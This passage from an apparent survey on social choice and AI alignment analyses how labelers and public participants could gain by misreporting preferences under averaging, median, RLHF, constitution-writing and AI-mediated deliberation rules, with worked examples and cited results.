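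The independent-markets rule can be inefficient. If one person wants (80, 20, 0) and another wants (80, 0, 20), it produces (60, 20, 20). Both would prefer (80, 10, 10), which gives the first project the 80 they agree on. Freeman and colleagues prove that no proportional rule in their family of sliding phantoms can always avoid this kind of inefficiency.

A developer could treat a machine's weights as a budget if none is negative. With two features, this gives the rule with evenly spaced phantoms described above, which again sets a passenger's value at 0.67 pedestrians. With more features, the proof of strategyproofness no longer applies to people who care only about the direction of the weights.

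### Settling for small gains from lying

A rule can be approximately strategyproof, meaning that there is a limit to how much anyone can gain by lying. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, measure this with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a lie can multiply someone's payoff. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. In their setting, people report which projects they like, and each person's payoff is the share of the budget that goes to the projects they actually like.

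Brandl and colleagues had already proved that, in this setting, no efficient rule that guarantees everyone a payoff above zero can be fully strategyproof. Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash product rule, which maximizes the product of everyone's payoffs, is efficient and fair and has an incentive ratio of 2, meaning that no one can more than double their payoff by lying. They also prove that no coalition can more than double every member's payoff by lying. Finally, they show that no rule has a lower ratio if it meets any one of several sets of fairness and efficiency conditions, all of which the Nash rule satisfies.

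An example worked out from their definitions shows how people can gain by misreporting. Three people like only the park, two like the pool and the library, one likes the park and the library, and one likes the park and the pool. With honest reports, the Nash rule gives the park 65 percent and the other two about 17 percent each, so the person who likes the park and the pool gets a payoff of 83 percent. If this person claims to like only the pool, the park still gets 57 percent because of its other supporters, and the pool gets 43 percent, which raises this person's payoff to 100 percent.

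Other rules allow much larger gains from lying. The maximum payment rule gives each person an equal share of the money, funds the most popular project with all its supporters' shares, and repeats this with the people who are left. Suppose that 10 people like B and C, 3 like A and B, 9 like only A, and 2 like only C. B wins first with 13 supporters, and C gets 2/24 of the money. If one of the two people who like only C pretends to like A as well, A also has 13 supporters. If A wins the tie, it gets those 13 shares, and the 11 people left all like C. C then gets 11/24 of the money, so the liar's payoff rises from 8 to 46 percent.

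Aziz and colleagues simulated votes by 100 people on 10 projects, using three ways of generating preferences. The table gives the range across the three.

| Rule | Worst-case incentive ratio | Votes that someone could manipulate | Average of the largest gain factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 2 | 100% | 1.11–1.18 |
| Egalitarian (helps the worst-off first) | Grows with the number of projects | 97–100% | 1.73–1.74 |
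| Fair utilitarian (spends equal shares on broadly popular projects) | Grows with the number of voters | 70–92% | 1.10–1.17 |
| Maximum payment | Grows with the number of voters | 89–99% | 1.29–2.52 |

Under the Nash rule, someone could almost always gain by lying, but usually by less than a fifth. Learning what everyone else wants may take more effort than that gain is worth. This argument works for ordinary citizens with small stakes, but it is weaker for a contractor who stands to gain 15 percent of a large budget. A limit on the liar's gain also doesn't limit the harm to others. In the park example, the person who likes the park and the library drops from 83 to 57 percent.

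By this measure, averaging preference vectors does badly when groups are far apart. If the majority is honest, a 40 percent minority at 170° from it can misreport and raise the share of choices on which it agrees with the machine from 16 to 29 percent. At 180° the share can rise from 0 to 23 percent, so the ratio is infinite.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a similar measure for the geometric median, comparing distances from the voter's ideal, and prove that it has no general limit either. But there is very probably a limit when there are many voters and their reports are drawn independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. This limit is loose when opinion is much more spread out along one dimension than along others. Voters can then also gain by shifting their reports toward the polarized dimension, so strategic voters could make the reports look more polarized than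 people are, which would further increase the incentive to lie. Rescaling the dimensions before taking the median can reduce the problem, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to find the right scale in general.

### Secrecy and limits on reports

A developer who keeps the rule secret makes an exact best response harder to find, but does less to prevent rough exaggeration, which needs much less information. Suppose a 40 percent minority is 30° from an honest majority. If the minority reports honestly, the aggregate vector is 18° from the minority's true vector. If the minority exaggerates and reports a vector 131.8° from the majority's, the aggregate overshoots but is closer, at 12° on the other side. This exaggeration does worse than honesty only when the groups are less than about 26° apart.

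Secrecy also gives an advantage to insiders who learn the rule, and it stops outsiders from checking whether the rule is fair. Strategyproof rules don't need secrecy. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that under random dictatorship, people have no reason to lie whether or not they know each person's chance of being drawn, as long as those chances don't depend on the reports.

Limits on what people can report do more, but their effects vary. Fixing the length of the vectors still lets groups change the direction of the average, while forbidding negative weights helped the minority in the driving example. Allowing only a yes-or-no vote on each case removes exaggeration completely, but it also removes any information about how strongly people feel. Limits can also misrepresent honest people, such as someone whose true weight on a feature is negative.

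### The rules compared

The table gives the expected share of disputed cases that a 40 percent minority wins under four procedures. The figures for strategic averaging assume that each group acts as one player. At 150° and above, they also assume that payoffs are cosine and that the minority can secretly randomize as a group. The median column applies to both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median, without phantoms.

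| Opposition angle φ | Averaging, truthful | Averaging, strategic | Median | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 60° | 39% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 90° | 37% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 120° | 34% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 150° | 26% | 11% | 0% | 40% |
| 160° | 20% | 17% | 0% | 40% |
| 170° | 11% | 21% | 0% | 40% |
| 180° | 0% | 23% | 0% | 40% |

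## Models trained on people's comparisons

Developers who train a language model on people's judgments have to combine judgments that conflict. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which scores responses, to predict the labelers' choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its earlier behavior. In this game, the labelers are the players, their comparisons are their reports, and the scoring and training together are the aggregation rule.

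Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a preference vector to each person and then averaged the vectors. Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single set of scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use for this, a labeler picks response x over response z with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(z))),

where r is the score. With a lead of one point, x wins 73 percent of comparisons. If 60 percent of labelers always prefer x and 40 percent always prefer z, the fitted lead is 0.41 points. The lead would be the same if every labeler were unsure and leaned 60 to 40 toward x, so nobody can tell from the scores whether there is a minority at all.

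### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With more than two responses, pooling people's comparisons works like the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate against the other responses equals its actual one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank responses by their actual average win rate, which is the Borda score on another scale.

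The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating it for RLHF in 2023. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that the three also showed that labelers can gain by misreporting.

For example, suppose 60 percent of labelers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, A, C. Labelers see every pair equally often, and the trained model always gives the highest-scoring response.

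| Majority reports | Minority reports | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | C's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (truthful) | B, A, C (truthful) | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| A, B, C (truthful) | B, C, A | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If everyone is honest, A wins. The minority can make B win by pretending that A is worse than C. The majority can respond by pretending that B is worse than C, and A wins again. If each group acts as one player, the last row is a pure-strategy equilibrium, because the majority has its favorite and B can't win more than 40 percent of its comparisons whatever the minority reports. But C now has a higher score than B, which every labeler prefers to C. A model that sometimes gives responses other than A would shift toward C more than toward B.

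Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the example, the minority's lie would then have no effect, because 40 percent of labelers can't reverse a comparison on which the other 60 percent agree. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the Copeland rule can still be manipulated in other cases.

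### How one labeler can ruin the result

A real reward model has to score responses that no labeler has seen, so it can't learn a separate score for each response. It learns how much labelers value features that many responses share, and this gives labelers another way to manipulate it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this with k labelers who each compare n fixed pairs. Each labeler has a true preference vector and wants the final model to score well by it. A strategic labeler picks a false vector and makes every comparison as someone with that vector would. The developer wants to maximize the labelers' average satisfaction.

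In one of their examples, given here with invented feature names, one labeler cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each. Response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both labelers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first labeler's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

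Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeler. The liar pretends that A gives them no satisfaction, so the method switches to B.

One example involves a feature that none of the labelers cares about. In a simplified version, eleven labelers each report a vector of length at most 1.

| | Accuracy | Politeness | Headings |
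|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| True weights of each of ten labelers | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights of the eleventh labeler | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reported weights of the eleventh labeler | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With honest reports, A wins by 0.99 to 0.01. The eleventh labeler wants B because it is very slightly more polite, but honestly reporting a love of politeness achieves nothing. By claiming to love headings, this labeler raises B's reported total to 1.00, and B wins. The labelers' true total satisfaction falls by 99 percent, while the liar gains only 0.01. (The paper's own figures add up the labelers' satisfaction, although it defines welfare as the average. The proportional loss is the same.)

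The example works only because the other ten labelers care so little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each would pick the accurate response only 52 percent of the time. If all true vectors had length 1, as in the two-group game, one labeler could not outweigh ten who agree.

The bad result is also not an equilibrium, because any one of the ten could restore A by claiming to care about accuracy as strongly as the limit allows. A would then lead by so much that no report from the eleventh labeler could reverse the result. The example shows that one liar among honest labelers can do great damage, but if everyone is strategic, the others can undo it by exaggerating too.

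### What it costs to remove the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite response, worth 1 to them. They share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each, and every other response is worth almost nothing to them. The second choice gives a total welfare of 9.9, while any one labeler's favorite gives about 1.

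A strategyproof method can't reliably find the shared second choice. By Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance, such a method can only pick at random among rules of two kinds. One kind follows a single labeler, who will pick their own favorite. The other allows only two fixed results, which probably won't include the second choice if there are many possible responses. More data doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the developer knows every reported vector exactly.

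Random dictatorship reaches this limit if every response is worth at least zero to every labeler, because each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting their favorite. With ten labelers, the loss is tenfold only if they each prefer a different response but agree on an excellent compromise. The proof also requires at least three possible responses, because no such compromise exists between two.

### A median that allows for uncertainty

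Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own theorem by assuming that the model can vary each feature independently. For example, it could make its responses more formal without making them longer or less accurate. They then propose an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate:

1. Fit a preference vector to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each fitted vector, mark out the region that probably contains the vector the labeler reported.
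3. Take one vector from each region and calculate the median on each feature. Do this for every possible selection.
4. Choose the model behavior whose worst score under any of these medians is highest.

Taking the coordinate-wise median of the reported vectors would be strategyproof if the developer knew those vectors exactly. The model would push each feature as far as it could in the direction of the median's sign. A labeler who wants more formality could change that sign only by claiming to want less, which would hurt them. The coordinate-wise median is no longer strategyproof when only the direction of the vector matters.

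With limited data, the fitted vectors contain errors, and a labeler might gain by exaggerating to make sure that an estimate has the right sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this gain is at most roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well the labeler's questions cover all the behaviors that the model might adopt, because a lie could lead to any of them.

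The guarantee for average welfare is weaker. With k labelers, d features and n comparisons per labeler, the loss is at most roughly proportional to √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with the second term also multiplied by a measure of how informative the questions are. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. With 1,000 labelers and 15 features, k√(d/n) falls below 1 only after 15 million comparisons per labeler. The actual loss could be much smaller than this bound.

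The welfare guarantee also needs an assumption that the paper doesn't state. Its proof relies on the median of the labelers' vectors approaching their average as the number of labelers grows, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60 percent of labelers slightly favor formality, giving it a weight of 0.1, and 40 percent strongly oppose it, giving it a weight of −1. The average is −0.34, so average welfare is highest when the model is as informal as possible. But the median is 0.1, so the algorithm makes the model as formal as possible, however many labelers there are.

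### One model that acts like a lottery

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from the model's effect on people instead of its weights. They consider a model that answers a series of two-option questions, picking each option with some probability. For every question, they take the difference between the two options' features and multiply it by the probability of the first option minus one half. They call the average of these vectors over all questions the model's impact. Multiplying each entry of the impact by a person's weight for that feature, then adding the results, gives that person's welfare relative to what it would be under a model that picks at random.

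A single model can replace random dictatorship, the lottery that draws a person at random and adopts their ideal impact. The lottery's expected impact is the average of people's ideal impacts. The set of possible impacts is convex, meaning that any weighted average of possible impacts is also possible, so it contains this average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each point inside the set corresponds to exactly one choice of the model weights that matter for the questions asked. If the average lies inside the set, a developer can therefore use the corresponding model instead of the lottery, and everyone's expected welfare stays the same. If it lies on the edge, a model can come arbitrarily close to it but not reach it.

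In a small example worked out from their definitions, 60 percent of people want more of a single feature and 40 percent want less. Half the questions are minor, with a difference of 1 unit between the options, and half are serious, with a difference of 3 units.

| | Minority wins minor questions | Minority wins serious questions | Minority's wins weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 40% | 40% |
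| Single model with the same impact | 46% | 38% | 40% |

The single model is more decisive when more is at stake. The minority wins about 42 percent of all questions instead of 40 percent, but slightly less than 40 percent of the serious ones. The equivalence therefore holds for expected welfare but not for each type of question, so a developer could not use the single model to guarantee the minority 40 percent of every kind of dispute.

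This answers part of the objection to leaving decisions to chance, because nobody has to draw a person and language models usually choose their words partly at random anyway. But two users who ask the same question can still get opposite answers, as they can when a machine draws a new person for each case. This hardly matters in a chat about writing style, but in decisions about who gets a kidney, people object to treating identical patients differently, whether the chance is in the draw or in the model.

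Ordinary RLHF comes close to such a lottery under certain conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training questions have the same mix as the questions the model will face, and the model picks options with the fitted probabilities, its impact is the same as if it followed a randomly drawn labeler on each question. If each labeler always gives the same answer to the same question and supplies a fixed share of the answers to every question, this is a random dictatorship and therefore strategyproof. A model that always picks the higher-scoring option would instead choose what the 60 percent prefer on every question in the example. How a developer uses the fitted scores can therefore matter to a minority as much as how it collects the comparisons.

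The result changes if labelers answer with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who reports a vector twice as long then gives the same answers more consistently and pulls the model further in their direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a longer vector in one's true direction is always better, so there is no best report. The game therefore has no equilibrium, not even a mixed one.

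This is less serious than it sounds, because real labelers submit answers, not vectors. A labeler who gives definite answers can be no more consistent than one who always picks the response they truly prefer. Under the same conditions, their formula implies that always picking that response is the best strategy whatever the other labelers do. The game then has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which labelers hide their doubts but never reverse a real preference. As with the averaging rule, the vector game has no such equilibrium because players can report vectors of unlimited length.

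### Results on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much total welfare is lost under random dictatorship, using four sets of human choices. The food data come from 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, and the language-model data from 2,387 people who compared responses. The table shows the loss from an equal-chance lottery, as a share of the highest possible total welfare, next to the average size of the majority on each question.

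| Choices about | Number of features | Average share of people on the majority side | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 5 | 83% | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 7 | 76% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 20 | 71% | 41.8% |

The loss grows as people disagree more. On the Moral Machine data, it would be even larger, at 59 percent, if everyone cared equally about every question and all questions divided people to the same degree. In these data, the lottery more often goes against the majority on evenly divided questions, where less total welfare is at stake.

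A loss of 16 to 42 percent is far smaller than the worst cases in the theorems, but it is a lot to give up for honest reports, especially if people would have been honest anyway. However, when people choose with almost no hesitation, random dictatorship spreads welfare most evenly among them.

On the language-model data, random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and maximizing total welfare all still leave some people worse off than they would be with a model that picks at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to prevent this by maximizing total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. Most of the resulting loss in total welfare comes from a few people whose preferences are hard to satisfy. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that their method is strategyproof, and one version of it maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person, the same goal that made MaxMin-RLHF manipulable.

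All these figures were calculated as if the fitted vectors were people's true preferences. When Wojtowicz and colleagues also allowed for squared features, the predictions clearly improved only for kidney patients, where decisions based on the simpler vectors reduced total welfare by about 1 percent. The vectors are least reliable for the Moral Machine, where they predicted only 60 percent of the choices not used to fit them, so some of the apparent disagreement there is probably noise.

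### Payments, changing weights and repeated filtering

Payments can also remove the reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several proposals that extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which people pay for the loss their reports cause others. In the example about detail and warmth, the first labeler gains 0.25 by lying, and the second loses 0.5. If the first labeler had to pay that 0.5, lying would not be worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. A developer would have to charge labelers, whom it normally pays, and express their views about a model's behavior in money.

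Hao and Duan studied labelers who give feedback in turn. In their method, as Kleine Buening and colleagues explain, the developer takes a weighted average of the feedback and gradually shifts weight toward the most accurate labeler, which rewards truthful reporting. The method suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a program works. In a dispute about values, the developer would need some other standard of accuracy, and if that standard were agreement with most labelers, a sincere minority would lose its influence.

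Repetition doesn't always encourage strategic reporting. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a system that learns from its own past outputs. In every round, the model's owner selects outputs to train on, and the public then decides which outputs to share and keep. If this continues indefinitely, the only content that survives is what the public likes best among the content the owner likes best.

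Suppose the owner likes responses A and B equally and dislikes C, and the public ranks them C, B, A. The system ends up producing only B. The public can't bring back C by lying, because the owner's selection removes it anyway. A lie could only replace B with A. The owner can't gain by lying, because everything that survives is already among the owner's favorites. Falahati and colleagues' theorems imply that if both sides care only about the long-run result, honesty is always a best response for both, so the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium.

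The outcome may still be bad, because the owner's preferences come first and variety disappears. Falahati and colleagues prove that when the two sides' favorites differ, no process of this kind can at once keep content that only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point. Repeated influence from two groups with opposed views does not necessarily make a model cycle, since that depends on the rule that combines their choices. Here the two sides act one after the other, and their choices don't cancel out as they would in an average.

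### When every labeler is strategic

Most of this research is about whether one labeler can gain by lying, and much less is about whether the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium when everyone may lie. An and Du list resistance to strategic labelers as an open problem. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on truthful reporting and a model by Wu and colleagues in which several parties compete for influence over a system.

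In the literature on alignment, "equilibrium" usually refers to a different game from strategic reporting. In the approach that Cai and colleagues describe, two versions of a language model compete to produce the response that people prefer. At equilibrium, no other version would win more than half of the comparisons against the chosen one. The labelers aren't players in this game, and the theory takes their comparisons as given. Labelers may therefore still have a reason to change their answers, even when such training is proven to converge.

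The test from the averaging game applies to the setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Suppose a developer averages the reported vectors, each of length at most 1, and the model can vary each feature independently. The model then pushes each feature up or down according to the sign of that feature's average. Suppose also that a majority and a minority want opposite things on all d features, and that each group acts as one player.

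If the majority knows the minority's report, it can win every feature by putting slightly more total weight on each one. If the minority knows the majority's report, it can put all its weight on the feature where the majority's weight is smallest. With a minority share of α, the minority brings a weight of α to that feature, against at most (1 − α)/√d from the majority. So if

√d > (1 − α)/α,

the minority can always win at least one feature. The majority can always win all of them. No result satisfies both, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. If √d is smaller than (1 − α)/α, the majority can spread its weight evenly and win everything, which is an equilibrium.

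| Minority's share α | Smallest number of features with no pure-strategy equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 82 |

This resembles the Colonel Blotto game more than matching pennies. The minority does well by concentrating on a few features and keeping its choice secret. When a machine used only the direction of the average, complete opposition removed the equilibrium regardless of the number of features. Here, if the minority is small, removing the equilibrium also requires many features, so that the majority has to spread its weight thinly. A reward model with hundreds of features would easily have enough if two organized groups disagreed about all of them and the developer could vary each one separately.

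### What real training changes

A few dozen answers are too few for a labeler to report a precise vector or for the developer to recover one. The data would be too noisy to distinguish a report at 121.8° from one at 131.8°, so groups are unlikely to follow the exact cycle or mixed strategy that the two-group model predicts. Cruder exaggeration is still possible, as when labelers who dislike a style always vote against it, whatever the response says. Because each comparison counts only once, limited data also caps a labeler's influence, much as the fixed vector length does in the two-group game. Unlike in that game, someone who supplies more comparisons has more influence.

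The incentive is weaker still with thousands of labelers, because each one can barely change the outcome. The two-group result, which depends on groups acting together, matters more if many labelers work for one contractor, belong to the same campaign or copy each other's answers. A developer who also learns from users' ratings can't easily tell an organized group from many people who happen to agree.

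Instructions can change what the comparisons measure. If a developer tells labelers to choose the more accurate response and checks their work against known answers, a labeler who votes for personal preferences risks losing the job. Labelers may also care little about how the finished model behaves. For both reasons, the two-group game is less realistic for routine labeling. But if the instructions ask for "the better response" and leave labelers to decide what that means, the conflict over values remains. If the instructions are more specific, whoever writes them faces that conflict instead.

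Labelers rarely know how much weight their comparisons carry, which ones the developer discards, or what other training follows. As with a secret rule, this ignorance makes a precise cycle less likely but does little to stop rough exaggeration. Users can learn by trial and error what works if the developer retrains the model often and they can see how its behavior changes.

The original two-group game also loses its pure-strategy equilibrium only when the groups are almost completely opposed. For a 40 percent minority, that means the groups disagree on more than 77 percent of all choices. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which direction was better on each feature and differed over how much it mattered. In the Moral Machine and language-model data, people disagreed about which direction was better on many features. An average majority of 71 or 80 percent in those data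 could come from two opposed camps or from people who disagree in many different combinations. If training comparisons cover accuracy, clarity and working code as well as contested questions, disagreement is probably well below the threshold. It could exceed the threshold if a developer collects comparisons only on abortion, immigration and gun control.

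## Public consultations, language-model mediators and AI delegates

Besides having labelers compare a model's outputs, developers also ask people directly how a model should behave. Whether anyone can gain by misreporting again depends on how the answers are turned into a decision. Staff often make part of that decision, which makes the game harder to specify.

### A constitution written by the public

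Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on a written list of principles, or constitution. For each prompt, a grading model selects which of two responses better fits a principle. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports a consultation in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for such principles. The 1,002 participants were US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but all had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends.

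Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The organizers combined the votes as follows:

1. Software sorted participants into opinion groups with similar voting records. It found two.
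2. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed.
3. The organizers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723.
4. They merged near-duplicates and reworded the results as instructions to the grading model.

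Participants read in the instructions that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. Huang and colleagues do not mention telling them how the scores would work. Nobody could have known the cutoff in advance, because it depended on the final ranking.

Multiplying the shares protects minorities far better than averaging does. Suppose the groups have 800 and 200 members. If 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one accept a statement, it has 90 percent support overall but scores 0.67 and fails. If 86 percent of each group accept it, it scores 0.74 and passes. Even when everyone in the larger group accepts a statement, 28 percent of the smaller group, less than 6 percent of all participants, can block it.

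The larger group has the same veto, so neither group can get a statement adopted if the other opposes it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the consultation, gives two statements that failed for this reason, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The model still has to respond when these values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that someone must still use discretion when a constitution's principles conflict.

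### How participants could game the constitution

If the cutoff and the groups were fixed, voting against a statement one likes could only hurt its chances. But statements compete for a limited number of places, so a group can help its favorite by voting against an acceptable rival. In an example worked out from the scoring rule, one place is left for X, Y or Z. Everyone accepts X and Y, but the majority prefers X and the minority prefers Y. Everyone likes Z least, and only half of each group accepts it. Each group either votes honestly on all three statements or votes against the other group's favorite and honestly on the rest.

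| Majority | Minority | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | X or Y, by a coin toss |
| Against Y | Honest | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | X |
| Honest | Against X | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Y |
| Against Y | Against X | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Z |

The second and third rows are pure-strategy equilibria. In each, one group blocks its rival's favorite and the other does not block, because if both did, the result would be Z, which both like least. The votes would then seem to show deep disagreement about two statements that everybody accepts.

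Participants could also try to change their opinion group. One vote changes the agreement share of a 200-member group four times as much as that of an 800-member group. Someone who copied the smaller group's votes on other statements might be sorted into it and gain that extra influence, though the copied votes would also count toward the results for those statements.

Participants can also manipulate the result by adding statements. Anthropic considered keeping duplicate statements, which it thought might better preserve majority opinion, but that would have let a group give an idea more weight by submitting it in several wordings.

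None of this was likely in the actual consultation. Participants had little at stake and voted on only 34 statements each on average, so a small group could not count on all its members seeing the same statement. Participants also mostly agreed. On a scale of division where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, which corresponds to a vote of 87.5 to 12.5 percent if nobody passes. However, Huang and colleagues did not test for strategic voting, and the result could be different in a repeat where participants knew the rule and had organized beforehand.

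### Rankings that inform OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI chose prompts for which the best response might be a matter of opinion.

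A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes by having a researcher read the responses and by running an automated procedure that kept whichever proposals brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. Staff then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI does not say what it told participants about these steps.

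If the automated step counts agreement pair by pair and can produce any ranking of the responses, it would choose the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, which is Kemeny's rule. With three or more responses, people can sometimes manipulate this rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 35 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, 40 percent rank them B, A, C, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. The best-fitting ranking is A, B, C, which matches 70 percent of the pairwise preferences. If the second group instead reports A as its last choice, the best fit becomes B, C, A, which puts that group's favorite first. If the first group responds by reporting B as its last choice, the winner is C, the response both groups like least.

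The real process weakens this incentive. A change to the Spec has to cover many prompts, and the reviewers also weigh safety policy and practical limits. Because their judgment is part of the rule, nobody can calculate an exact best response or prove that an equilibrium exists. Participants can still exaggerate by ranking a response they mildly dislike last or describing it as dangerous.

Later consultations have moved further from explicit voting. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on AI-led interviews with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Participants described their hopes and fears but did not vote on rules. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team that published the study in March 2026 uses its research to change Claude's behavior, but the page gives no formula for doing so. The introduction to the current version of Anthropic's *Claude's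 Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes continued investment in collective alignment, with final approval by staff from across the company.

### The Habermas Machine

A language model can also mediate between people who disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the Schulze voting method combines the predicted rankings to pick one. Participants then criticize the chosen statement in writing,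 and the system produces a revised one.

The participants are the players in this game, their written opinions and criticisms are their reports, and each one's payoff is how much they like the final statement. If the length of the reports is limited, the number of possible texts is huge but finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, though possibly only in mixed strategies.

A participant can change the predicted rankings by misreporting an opinion. Under the Schulze method, a draft that beats every other draft by majority wins. If the majorities among three drafts form a cycle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest. Suppose two of five participants rank the drafts A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, C, A; C, A, B; and B, A, C. If the predictions are accurate, A beats each of the other drafts three to two and wins. The participant who ranks them B, A, C could instead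 write an opinion that attacks the main idea of A, so that the model predicts the ranking B, C, A. C then beats A three to two, A still beats B three to two, and B beats C four to one. A and B tie for first place, and if a coin toss settles ties, B's chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

This is hard to do in the first round, because participants write before they see any drafts, but easier when they criticize a statement they have already read.

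A misreport can also affect which drafts the system produces. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to write many near-copies of the same answer, and that these can change the result of a Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B and 40 percent prefer B to A, so A wins. If the model also writes B2, a slightly worse version of B, the rankings become A, B, B2 and B, B2, A. With two points for first place and one for second, 100 voters give B 140 points and A 120, so B wins. Under Borda, a participant could therefore gain by writing an opinion that leads the model to draft several versions of their view. The Schulze method prevents this, because A still beats each version of B by 60 to 40.

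Honest people may also have a reason to change what they write. If the second model misreads someone's style, that person may do better by stating their view more bluntly than they would to a human reader.

The study had 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and group members' views moved closer together after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. They replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample.

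The study did not test strategic behavior. The 56 percent figure measures how much people liked the statements, and it would also rise if a participant got a better statement by exaggerating. A convergence of views is not evidence of honesty either, since someone who overstated their position at the start and reported it truthfully at the end would appear to have compromised.

### Delegates that report for people

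An AI delegate is a language model that submits a report on someone's behalf. People often fail to find their best response, as many participants in the Karlsruhe budget experiment did. A program given the rule and an estimate of the other reports could calculate their best response almost immediately. A consultation that gets mostly sincere answers today might therefore get strategic ones once delegates are common, even if its rule and the participants' preferences stay the same.

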